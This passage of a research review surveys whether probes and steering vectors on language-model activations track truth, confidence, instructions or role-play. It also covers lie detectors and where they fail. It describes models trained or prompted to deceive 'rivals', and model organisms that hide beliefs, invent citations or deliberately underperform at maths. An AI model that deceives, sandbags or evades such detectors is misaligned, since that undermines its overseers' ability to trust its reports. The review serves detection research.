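Kumaran and colleagues probed the activation over the line break just after the answer, before the model reads the request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.89 whether the model would later reject the answer. The AUROC was 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.48, about chance, for token probability. This fits Lu's finding that the verdict is readable before anyone asks for it and doesn't reduce to token probability.

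The model also seems to use this information. When the researchers replaced the answer's input with an average, the model could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break in just one layer brought back about three-quarters of that ability. Deleting only that activation had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information.

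The model's verdict on its own answer is somewhat related to truth. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it got a second try after checking its answers. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Stated confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.52), and the activation predicted this only weakly (0.61).

### Studies that find correctness and confidence apart

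Other work seems to contradict the idea that a correctness direction reads the model's opinion of its answer. Kumaran had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to each answer in front of an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC, while token probability predicted both about equally well. In the four models that did not reason at length, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

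Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Steering could also change the decision. Kumaran took the direction from low to high stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering along the remainder towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

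In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to a model's accuracy on each question, measured over 50 attempts, and another to its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, both probes worked, and the cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy that it does not use when stating its confidence.

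They then steered stated confidence. To find a direction, they used 11 prompts per question, calling for different levels of confidence, and subtracted the average activation for low stated confidence from the average for high. On a set of maths problems, pushing Mistral-7B along this direction raised its average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 23%. Directions fitted only on maths also worked on general knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, where stated confidence ranged from 4% to 76%. In Qwen2.5-7B the range was only 58% to 69%.

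In these tests the model stated a confidence without answering, so steering could not have changed its accuracy. When it had to answer in the same reply, steering its stated confidence more strongly made its answers worse. Miao and Ungar therefore read the accuracy probe in one run and steered the stated confidence to match it in another. They report that this improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

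A direction like this mostly controls a number in the output. It may also reflect the model following instructions. Comparing prompts for the same question controls for the question's content, but the high and low groups still differ in what the prompts told the model to express.

### How the findings fit together

The studies measure different kinds of confidence. Miao and Ungar use a stated percentage, Kumaran adds a decision to commit, and Lu uses a yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer. A direction can track the verdict but be only weakly related to the percentage. Lu acknowledges that the verdict may partly reflect commitment, in which case Lu's self-judgement direction and Kumaran's decision direction could be closely related. Both studies find that activations after an answer predict how the model later treats that answer better than they predict whether it is correct.

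Miao and Ungar also study a different kind of "accuracy" from Lu. Their probe uses the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. Lu compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which controls for the question's difficulty. A model could estimate difficulty well and still be unable to tell which of its two answers is right.

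A cosine near zero is also weak evidence that a model represents two properties separately, since probes at right angles can still give highly correlated scores, as Ying and colleagues show with their Mahalanobis cosine. In Miao and Ungar's results, the cosine between accuracy and stated confidence also varies with the method and the prompt, so no single angle describes how their model relates the two. When they replaced the regression probes with differences of means, the cosine reached 0.26 with prompts that asked only for a confidence level and −0.63 with prompts that also asked for an answer.

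Kumaran plotted the answers along both directions and found all four combinations of correct or wrong and commit or abstain, with correctness and commitment varying roughly independently. This is better evidence than the cosine. But in the same study, the directions for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3, so even the separation between kinds of confidence varies from model to model.

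### Do activations know more than the model says?

A correctness direction would be most useful if it caught mistakes that the model endorses. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with several output-based measures in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They supplied the answers instead of having the models write them. On TruthfulQA, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, while self-judgement, tested in four of the models, scored 0.44 to 0.64.

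Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored 0.51 or 0.52. Cho and colleagues also report that probes trained to predict entropy instead of correctness fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. So a direction that works on TruthfulQA doesn't measure entropy. Entropy's poor performance is expected on misconceptions, because a model can be as certain of the wrong answer as of the right one.

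These results seem to show a correctness signal beyond the model's verdict, but part of the advantage may come from TruthfulQA's wording. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.80, though a model that small is unlikely to know the truth about so many misconceptions. Namjoo and colleagues' six wording features reached 0.715 on the two-option version without any model. Cho and colleagues checked answer length and tested the probe on new paraphrases, but a paraphrased denial is usually still a denial, so the probe could still be relying on that cue.

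The classifier's advantage over self-judgement disappeared on ordinary questions. On three other datasets, Qwen2-7B's self-judgement scored 0.93 to 0.95, and a classifier on its activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA alone transferred poorly to those datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Training on several datasets together raised Qwen2-7B's average to 0.91, which is slightly worse than asking the model. So for this model, only the part of the signal that doesn't transfer beats self-judgement. This is compatible with Lu's results, but it doesn't show that the probe and the model's verdict agree on individual answers.

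### When the user asks again

Truth and confidence can also be separated within a conversation, because the model's confidence can change while the facts stay the same. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 200 trivia questions, then tried different follow-up messages. In one, Tran only asked the model to answer again. In another, Tran told the model it was wrong and suggested a plausible wrong answer. Tran took four measures before and after the follow-up, including the output of a probe that was fitted to the correctness of the first answers and then left unchanged.

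| Measure | Average change when asked again | AUROC for correctness, first answer | AUROC after a misleading correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | +0.14 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Self-judgement | +0.01 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

In Tran's results, token probability, the probe and self-judgement appear to be equally good measures of correctness on the model's first answer. After the user speaks again, only self-judgement still ranks correct answers well above wrong ones. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the three measures therefore have convergent validity only on the first answer.

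The probe's score rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that stayed wrong when the user asked again. It also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one supplied by the user, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that in this model, the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than truth.

The size of the rise is partly an artefact. The probe separated its own training questions perfectly, so wrong answers started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. Tran repeated the test on questions left out of training. Scores still rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but they barely changed in Qwen2-7B and fell in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral and Phi-4. The finding is also exploratory, since both hypotheses Tran registered in advance failed.

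Where the effect does hold, self-judgement can't easily explain it, since self-judgement rose by only 0.01 on the answers that stayed wrong. Willingness to commit doesn't explain it any better. When Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of these errors, compared with 62% of the answers that had stayed correct. Token probability rises when a model repeats itself, but among these errors its changes were only weakly related to changes in the probe's reading. Tran calls the reading "persistence", which describes the pattern but doesn't identify the property of the activations that produces it.

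## Does the direction follow instructions or the role being played?

An ordinary assistant is supposed to give true answers, so the true answer is usually the one its instructions call for. A direction that tracked the instructed answer would look like a truth direction until someone told the model to lie or to play a character with false beliefs. Those are also the situations where people most want a truth probe to work.

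### The ally and the rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game in which the true answer and the required answer can differ. The prompt gives the model a secret bit ("The access flag is currently set to 1"). The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. It answers with a letter, and which letter stands for which bit changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

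Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe for the required answer would be trained on the same labels and come out identical, so the training data can't show which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Here are four invented rival trials:

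| True bit | Required answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

To get the AUROC for the true bit, compare each trial where the bit is 1 with each trial where it is 0. The trial with a bit of 1 scores higher in one pair out of four (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25. For the required answer, every comparison runs the other way, so the AUROC is 0.75. A pair that is correct under one label is wrong under the other, and a tie counts half under both. On rival trials, then, the two AUROCs always add up to one:

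AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(required answer) = 1

An AUROC near 0 for the true bit means that the probe predicts the required answer almost perfectly.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and deceiving rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

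Models that were merely instructed to deceive rivals gave similar results, such as Qwen2.5-14B (0.019 against 1.000). Where Jayabahu plotted a reversal layer by layer, the ally-only probe read the true bit perfectly in some earlier layers and reversed only later. This may be because early layers carry the true bit and later layers carry the answer the model is about to give. Two other models learned to give rivals the same bit whatever the truth. Their ally-only probes did not reverse (0.815 and 0.969), perhaps because these models never computed an opposite answer that a probe could read.

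The secret bit is in the prompt, so the probe that scored 1.000 may just be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu checked this with a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B with instructions to deceive, a probe fitted on allies and rivals was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but no reward-trained model learned to play this version properly. When Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on stated bits unchanged to inferred ones, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, so that direction can't be a general truth direction.

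The comparison was also uneven, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and only the mixed probe was trained on labelled rival trials. The experiment therefore shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. It also doesn't show that the model uses the bit, and steering along the mixed direction barely changed the reward-trained Gemma's answers. A more practical problem for operators is that they have no labelled examples of a deception they haven't yet caught.

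### Refitting the probe for each instruction

Many studies fit a new probe for each prompt they compare. Jayabahu shows that this can be misleading, using Llama-3.1-8B and 14 wordings of the instruction about rivals. When a new probe was fitted only on ally trials for each wording, AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, fitted under another wording and reused unchanged, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

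In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements were true under a neutral prompt, a prompt to be honest, and a prompt to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B obeyed less readily and still judged 92% correctly when told to deceive. Long and colleagues then trained probes on the activation just before the answer. Under all three prompts, the probes accurately predicted the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for.

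They conclude that the model keeps its factual signal and changes only its choice of answer in later layers, but the probes can't establish this. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. Because they trained separate probes for each prompt, they would find high accuracy whether the truth direction stayed the same or flipped. Applying the probe from the honest prompt, unchanged, to activations under the deceptive prompt would show which happened.

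Long and colleagues' other evidence comes from the features that sparse autoencoders find in the activations. In Llama, the average features under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between about layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some features were active almost exclusively under one of the two instructions. However, each average combines true and false statements, so a feature that went from high to low on true statements and from low to high on false ones would leave it unchanged. The divergence shows that the model represents the instruction to deceive, but it provides little evidence about whether the instruction flips the model's representation of individual statements as true or false.

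### When the label is the instruction

Zou and colleagues' honesty recipe, and others like it, train a probe to distinguish activations under an honest instruction from activations under a dishonest one. The label is then "told to deceive", which is not the same as "lied". Jayabahu gives a simple formula for how often the two agree, when half the examples have each instruction and the deceptive one really does call for a lie:

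agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 12% of trials when instructed to be honest and 69% when instructed to deceive, so the instruction matched the model's behavior about 78% of the time (the average of 88% and 69%). Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the match was 100%. When a model always obeys, no trial can distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

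Jayabahu also tested whether a probe could detect the instruction when there was no lie, using inserted sentences that gave no value for the bit as the responses. A probe still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials with new wordings. A probe could therefore score high on this kind of data without ever responding to lying.

### Characters who are wrong about the facts

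Playing a character is different from lying on request, because a flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is sincere. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes follow the facts or the character. They wrote prompts for 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and chose 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which the character's view contradicts the facts. Three models each answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers.

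In this data, the label can be predicted from the system prompt alone, because every true answer comes from the assistant and every false one from a character. To address this, von Klinski and colleagues added a control in which both answers appear under the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed only by responding to the answer. For example, after "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", they inserted either the assistant's statement that the Moon landing was real or the character's statement that it was faked.

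They also built three sets of conflict cases:

- **Likelihood.** In a long game, wrong answers earn points and the assistant mostly gives them. By the final question, the model gives the wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her, and the pasted reply is 42 or 13.
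- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer breaks the rule, "(13)", and the wrong one obeys it, "[11]". Other cases ask for parentheses.

A probe that detected only the rival property would have an AUROC of 0 on the matching set. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data.

| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
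|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, main component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Short role-plays with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
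| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe in the table reversed on compliance, most of them almost completely. Another probe, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.196 when each answer had its own prompt, so its whole scale seems to run backwards. The reversals were less uniform in Google's Gemma models. In Gemma 4, three of the nine earlier probes had AUROCs well above 0.5 on compliance (0.795, 0.970 and 0.990).

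The plain-statement probe reversed too, which is surprising because its training data contained no instructions to obey or break. The link between truth and compliance must then come from the model itself. Perhaps the model represents wrong answers and badly formatted ones similarly, as unacceptable answers. That would be consistent with Lu's finding that directions fitted to correctness mostly follow the model's judgment of its own answer.

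### A probe trained against its rivals

Von Klinski and colleagues fitted the new probe on plain facts written as chat replies and on questions with an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No". They labelled the correct answer as true even when it broke the instruction. Truth conflicts with both obedience and likelihood in those cases, so logistic regression had to find a direction that depends on neither.

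The training was therefore designed to produce perfect scores on likelihood and compliance, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The characters are a better test because none of them appeared in the training data. The new probe scored 0.976 on them under the shared prompt, and at least 0.900 in the two Gemma models. It did worst on fictional worlds. In Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books was 0.693 under the shared prompt.

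Besides removing the rivals, reading the probe at a different position also helped. Without any new training examples, the plain-statement probe rose from 0.607 to 0.898 on the shared prompt when the researchers read the marker that ends the reply instead of the last word of the statement. Much of its weakness with characters therefore came from where it was read. Adding the instruction-breaking questions to the chat version raised it from 0.885 to 0.975. Only those questions fixed compliance, which rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

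The compliance scores also don't predict how well a probe works when the model plays a character. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score in the table but the best shared-prompt score of any earlier probe. A model may handle obeying a rule about brackets quite differently from staying in character.

The "Did you lie?" probe is the clearest case of a failure the three tests missed. In Gemma 4 it passed all three, with AUROCs of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990. It also separated the answers perfectly when each had its own prompt, but it scored 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are further rivals they haven't identified.

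The probe may be picking up the character's verdict on whether it lied. The researchers ask the model whether it just lied, and the probe reads the activation at its "Yes" or "No". If the model is playing a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing was real, it has lied from the character's point of view. If it stays in character for the follow-up question, the probe will mark true answers as lies. The Nora test would miss this, because it gives the model one private belief and doesn't ask it to speak from that belief. Results from Llama fit this explanation. When the researchers put both answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt, the same probe's AUROC rose from 0.328 to 0.991. That control also shows that pasting in an answer the model wouldn't have written is not enough to cause the failure.

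Reversals like these are common. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear probes in its tests gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset unlike their training data.

### Does role-play change what the model represents as true?

A probe can fail on a role-playing model because it reads something other than truth, or because the role has changed what the model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines the second possibility using models that play historical figures. The researchers wrote false statements that each figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and gave them to models playing that figure. They rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the model after it had asserted a claim and recorded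 how often it stood by the claim.

The table shows three kinds of fine-tuning in Llama 3.3 70B. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, tends to express harmful views on unrelated subjects. For this kind of fine-tuning, the probe figure is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, and the other figure covers a wider range of false claims.

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stood by false claims when challenged |
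|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Prompting alone and training on in-character answers both changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's readings. The largest rise was far less than 1, the difference between false and true. Ordinary role-play seems to leave the model's representation of the facts mostly intact, though heavier training can begin to change it.

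This result calls for caution. The probe read the statements in the user's turn, where the model hadn't asserted them, and von Klinski and colleagues point out that the model might never have said them itself. The historical beliefs scored 0.43 after the in-character training, which implies about 0.38 before it. The unmodified model's probe therefore already placed them more than a third of the way from false to true, so it may respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds. Scores were somewhat related to behaviour, though. Models defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average and about 7% of those one standard deviation below.

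The same work suggests another reason why the plain-statement probe did poorly with characters. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on bare text was at chance on chat-formatted statements in layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Von Klinski and colleagues read their plain-statement probe at layer 18, so it may have failed because of the chat format as much as the role-play.

### What the surrounding text says

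Probes also respond to kinds of context other than roles. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how a probe's score for an answer changed when relevant facts came before it. For a question about when New York has its shortest days, one of the facts was that December falls in New York's winter. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained on answers without preceding facts gave an average score of 0.50. The average rose to 0.78 after facts that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after facts that contradicted it.

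That is reasonable behaviour for a direction that tracks truth given the available information. But the score changed by about as much when the researchers replaced the facts with random characters, and by nearly as much when they used unrelated facts. Training the probe on examples that included relevant facts roughly halved these errors. Text that has no bearing on whether a statement is true can therefore change its truth score.

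Schouten and colleagues also found some evidence that models use these directions in reasoning. When they pushed Llama-2-13B's activations for the preceding facts towards falsehood, the probe's score for answers supported by those facts fell by about ten percentage points, and its score for answers they contradicted rose. This resembles the umbrella test that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed, except that the experiment measured another reading along the same direction rather than a decision.

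Whether a model adopts a claim or merely goes along with it may depend on how the claim was introduced. *Believe It or Not* gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts either through persuasive system prompts or by fine-tuning it on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true. Both methods led the model to use the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after being taught that cakes bake at 450°F. The prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged, and its internal representations still differed from those of real knowledge. The document-trained model usually defended the claim, and probes scored the claim much like a true statement.

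The exception was claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This model may have no single belief about gravity, in which case a belief probe would have no single correct reading.

### Default belief as the standard

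Von Klinski and colleagues score every answer against the model's default belief. They establish that belief much as Ren and colleagues do, by sampling five answers under the helpful assistant's prompt. A character's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if the character would believe the answer.

Their main argument is about safety. A person who reads that vaccines are a plot gets the same false information whether the model is lying, confused or in character, and a detector that accepted the character's beliefs would miss it. The standard is also practical, because a researcher can establish a model's default belief by asking it, without settling what it really believes. The standard also distinguishes lies from mistakes, since a model that consistently says Sydney is Australia's capital is not lying when it says so again.

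The assistant is itself a role that developers trained the model to play, and it isn't obvious why its beliefs should count as the model's own. If a novelist asks for a speech by a flat-earther, calling the speech a lie stretches the word, since Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires the intent that the listener accept the statement. A monitor that checked statements against the assistant's beliefs would also flag every villain in a story.

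Another problem is that default beliefs can change. After the training that produces emergent misalignment, the ordinary assistant may assert something false about an atrocity, and scoring the model against its new default would count it as honest. The gravity example shows that a default can also depend on how the question is asked.

Von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so default belief and truth agree on all the remaining ones. Success on their data therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks default belief rather than truth. Distinguishing the two would require misconceptions that the assistant consistently repeats and the character rejects. A probe for default belief should score these misconceptions high, while a probe for truth should score them low.

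Default belief seems a sensible standard for filtering false content out of a deployed assistant, though truth would arguably be even better. It works for deciding whether a model is being deceptive only if the ordinary assistant's answers match its beliefs. A model that has learned to conceal something will deny it in response to a neutral question, as it would to any other, and the procedure will record the denial as its belief.

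### Models that hide what they believe

Cooney, at the UK AI Security Institute, built 13 model organisms of this kind in June 2026. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man, but say they don't know when asked. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at maths. All of them reveal their secrets in their written reasoning.

Cooney had to show that the models held these beliefs at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the sentence by reflex, and neither would be a lie. Cooney therefore tested the hidden beliefs on tasks unlike the training data. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using *allée*, not *allé*. Across such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender 78% of the time, and those based on Qwen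 3.5 27B 60% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. Cooney found little comparable evidence for most of the earlier model organisms used to test lie detectors, so some of the "lies" in those tests may not have been lies.

For comparison, Cooney prompted 31 ordinary models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they knew. Detectors tended to be more accurate on models with greater general capability (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). Obedience might explain some of this trend. If more capable models follow prompts to lie or be honest more faithfully, a detector that detects the instruction will also be more accurate on them.

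The table gives median balanced accuracy and AUROC for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, on prompted lies and on the model organisms' trained lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
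| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yes-or-no probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. Their balanced accuracy fell further than their AUROC because Cooney had set the cut-off for calling something a lie using ordinary chat replies, and that cut-off worked badly on the new data. A probe can therefore retain some information about lying and still be nearly useless for flagging lies.

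To check whether training caused the poor detection, Cooney also gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a prompt. The instruction-trained probe and the unrelated-questions detector were still near chance, so they seem unable to detect this sort of denial whether it is trained or prompted. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning did weaken it. This probe did best on hidden beliefs but failed badly on von Klinski and colleagues' characters, so it is not robust to role-play.

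Cooney's results only weakly support a popular explanation for failures like these, which is that researchers train detectors on lies the model would not have told by itself. The instruction-trained probe learned from supplied sentences and the other two detectors learned from the models' own answers, yet one of those two did worst of all. Anthropic has also tested this explanation.

The results come from only two closely related base models, and Cooney made the organisms by training them to imitate a prompted model. Lies that emerged in some other way might be easier or harder to detect. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support a confident claim that a model lacks some belief, but might still be useful as one of several tools in an audit. A direction used in an audit needn't represent lying itself, because a correlate such as general misbehaviour could be enough for an auditor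 to decide where to look.

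## Does pushing along the direction make a model more truthful?

Probing shows what information a researcher can read from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests whether pushing the activations along a direction changes the output. If it does, the direction affects something the model uses, but the change alone doesn't show what that thing is.

### What a push can and can't show

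Suppose an activation has four numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is a copy of the first. The third measures the model's readiness to say yes and the fourth encodes the tense of the verb, and neither is related to truth in the test data. When someone asks whether the statement is true, later layers add the first number to the third, and a higher total makes the model more likely to answer TRUE.

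| Direction | AUROC for truth | Change in the total when pushed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First number (truth) | 1 | 1 |
| Second number (unused copy) | 1 | 0 |
| Third number (readiness to say yes) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fourth number (tense) | 0.5 | 0 |

If later layers act on the dot product u · h, a push of size α along d changes that product by α(u · d). The effect of steering therefore depends on how d lines up with u, while the AUROC depends on how well d separates true statements from false ones. A direction can have a high AUROC and little steering effect, or the reverse. Judged by the model's output alone, the third direction is as good as the first, because both make the model answer TRUE.

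Pushing along a direction tests whether a change along it is enough to change the output, while deleting the direction tests whether the output depends on it.

Pushing a model towards truth can also make it less accurate. Pushing along the first number makes the toy model label false statements TRUE. The same thing happens when a researcher steers a model that is judging a statement someone else wrote. When the model is writing its own answer, the push has to change which words it chooses. On Ravfogel and colleagues' account, a model is more confident in its stored answers when it registers the preceding text as true, so if a stored answer is a misconception, the push could make the model repeat it more confidently.

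### Early results

Inference-time intervention was the first well-known attempt to make a model's answers more truthful this way. Li and colleagues fitted directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions, then steered 48 attention heads along them and tested the model on the other half. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models classified each answer as true or false and as informative or not. The share of true answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The usual combined score, truth multiplied by informativeness, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

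About 98% of Alpaca's steered answers were still informative (the combined score divided by the truth score), so few were evasions such as "I have no comment". For Vicuna, another chat model, the informative share fell from 93% to 84% by the same calculation, so evasion probably accounts for part of its gain in truth score. The number of "no comment" answers grew as Li and colleagues increased the steering strength.

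They also compared several directions in the original LLaMA-7B, using the best strength for each.

| Direction | True answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Random | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Consistency search | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| Probe weights | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Difference of means | 45.1% | 28.8% |

The random direction did almost nothing, so the gain isn't just the result of disturbing the model. But the last column fits poorly with the claim that the push makes the model prefer truth. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, and the push raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Alpaca's multiple-choice accuracy rose by 4 points, while its share of true written answers doubled. The push would produce this pattern if it mainly changed the kind of answer the model writes, for instance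 by making it write more denials, since many of TruthfulQA's true answers are denials.

Showing the model worked examples from TruthfulQA had about the same effect as steering. When each method used 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B answered truthfully 49.5% of the time with examples, 49.1% with steering and 53.5% with both. The two gains overlap a lot, perhaps because both methods teach the model what a TruthfulQA answer looks like.

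Results on other datasets are better evidence of an effect on truthfulness, because a tendency to deny claims wouldn't help much there. Without refitting anything, Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. That test paired each true answer with a plausible false one, so the steered model was still close to the 50% expected from guessing. All three gains are far smaller than the one on TruthfulQA.

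Zou and colleagues steered models toward honesty later the same year. One version added a fixed vector from their honesty recipe. Another ran each input twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with one to be dishonest, and added the difference between the two activations. The second version worked much better. It is also very close to prompting, since the added vector is the difference the instructions make to the activations for that input. Better TruthfulQA scores therefore show that a vector can carry the effect of an instruction, but not that the vector represents honesty rather than the instruction.

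Marks and Tegmark's test was more demanding in one respect, because they steered models' verdicts on Spanish translations with directions fitted on other kinds of statement, such as facts about cities. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction for cities moved the model's verdicts on false translations 77% of the way to its verdicts on true ones. The logistic regression direction moved them only 13% of the way, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions moved the verdicts 58% and 55% of the way.

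The difference of means usually steered best in both Li and colleagues' and Marks and Tegmark's experiments. However, it also captures any other property on which the two classes differ, and some of its extra effect may come from those properties. Marks and Tegmark's results for the likelihood direction are consistent with this. The difference-of-means version moved false translations 70% of the way towards TRUE, while the logistic regression version moved them only 5%.

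### Truthfulness or sharper confidence?

Ying and colleagues measured the effect of a push on facts more directly. They used 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA and paired each right answer with a wrong answer of the same type, borrowed from another question. If the right answer was a person's name, so was the wrong one. They then computed

diff = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

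before and after steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15. A positive change means that the push increased the model's preference for the right answer.

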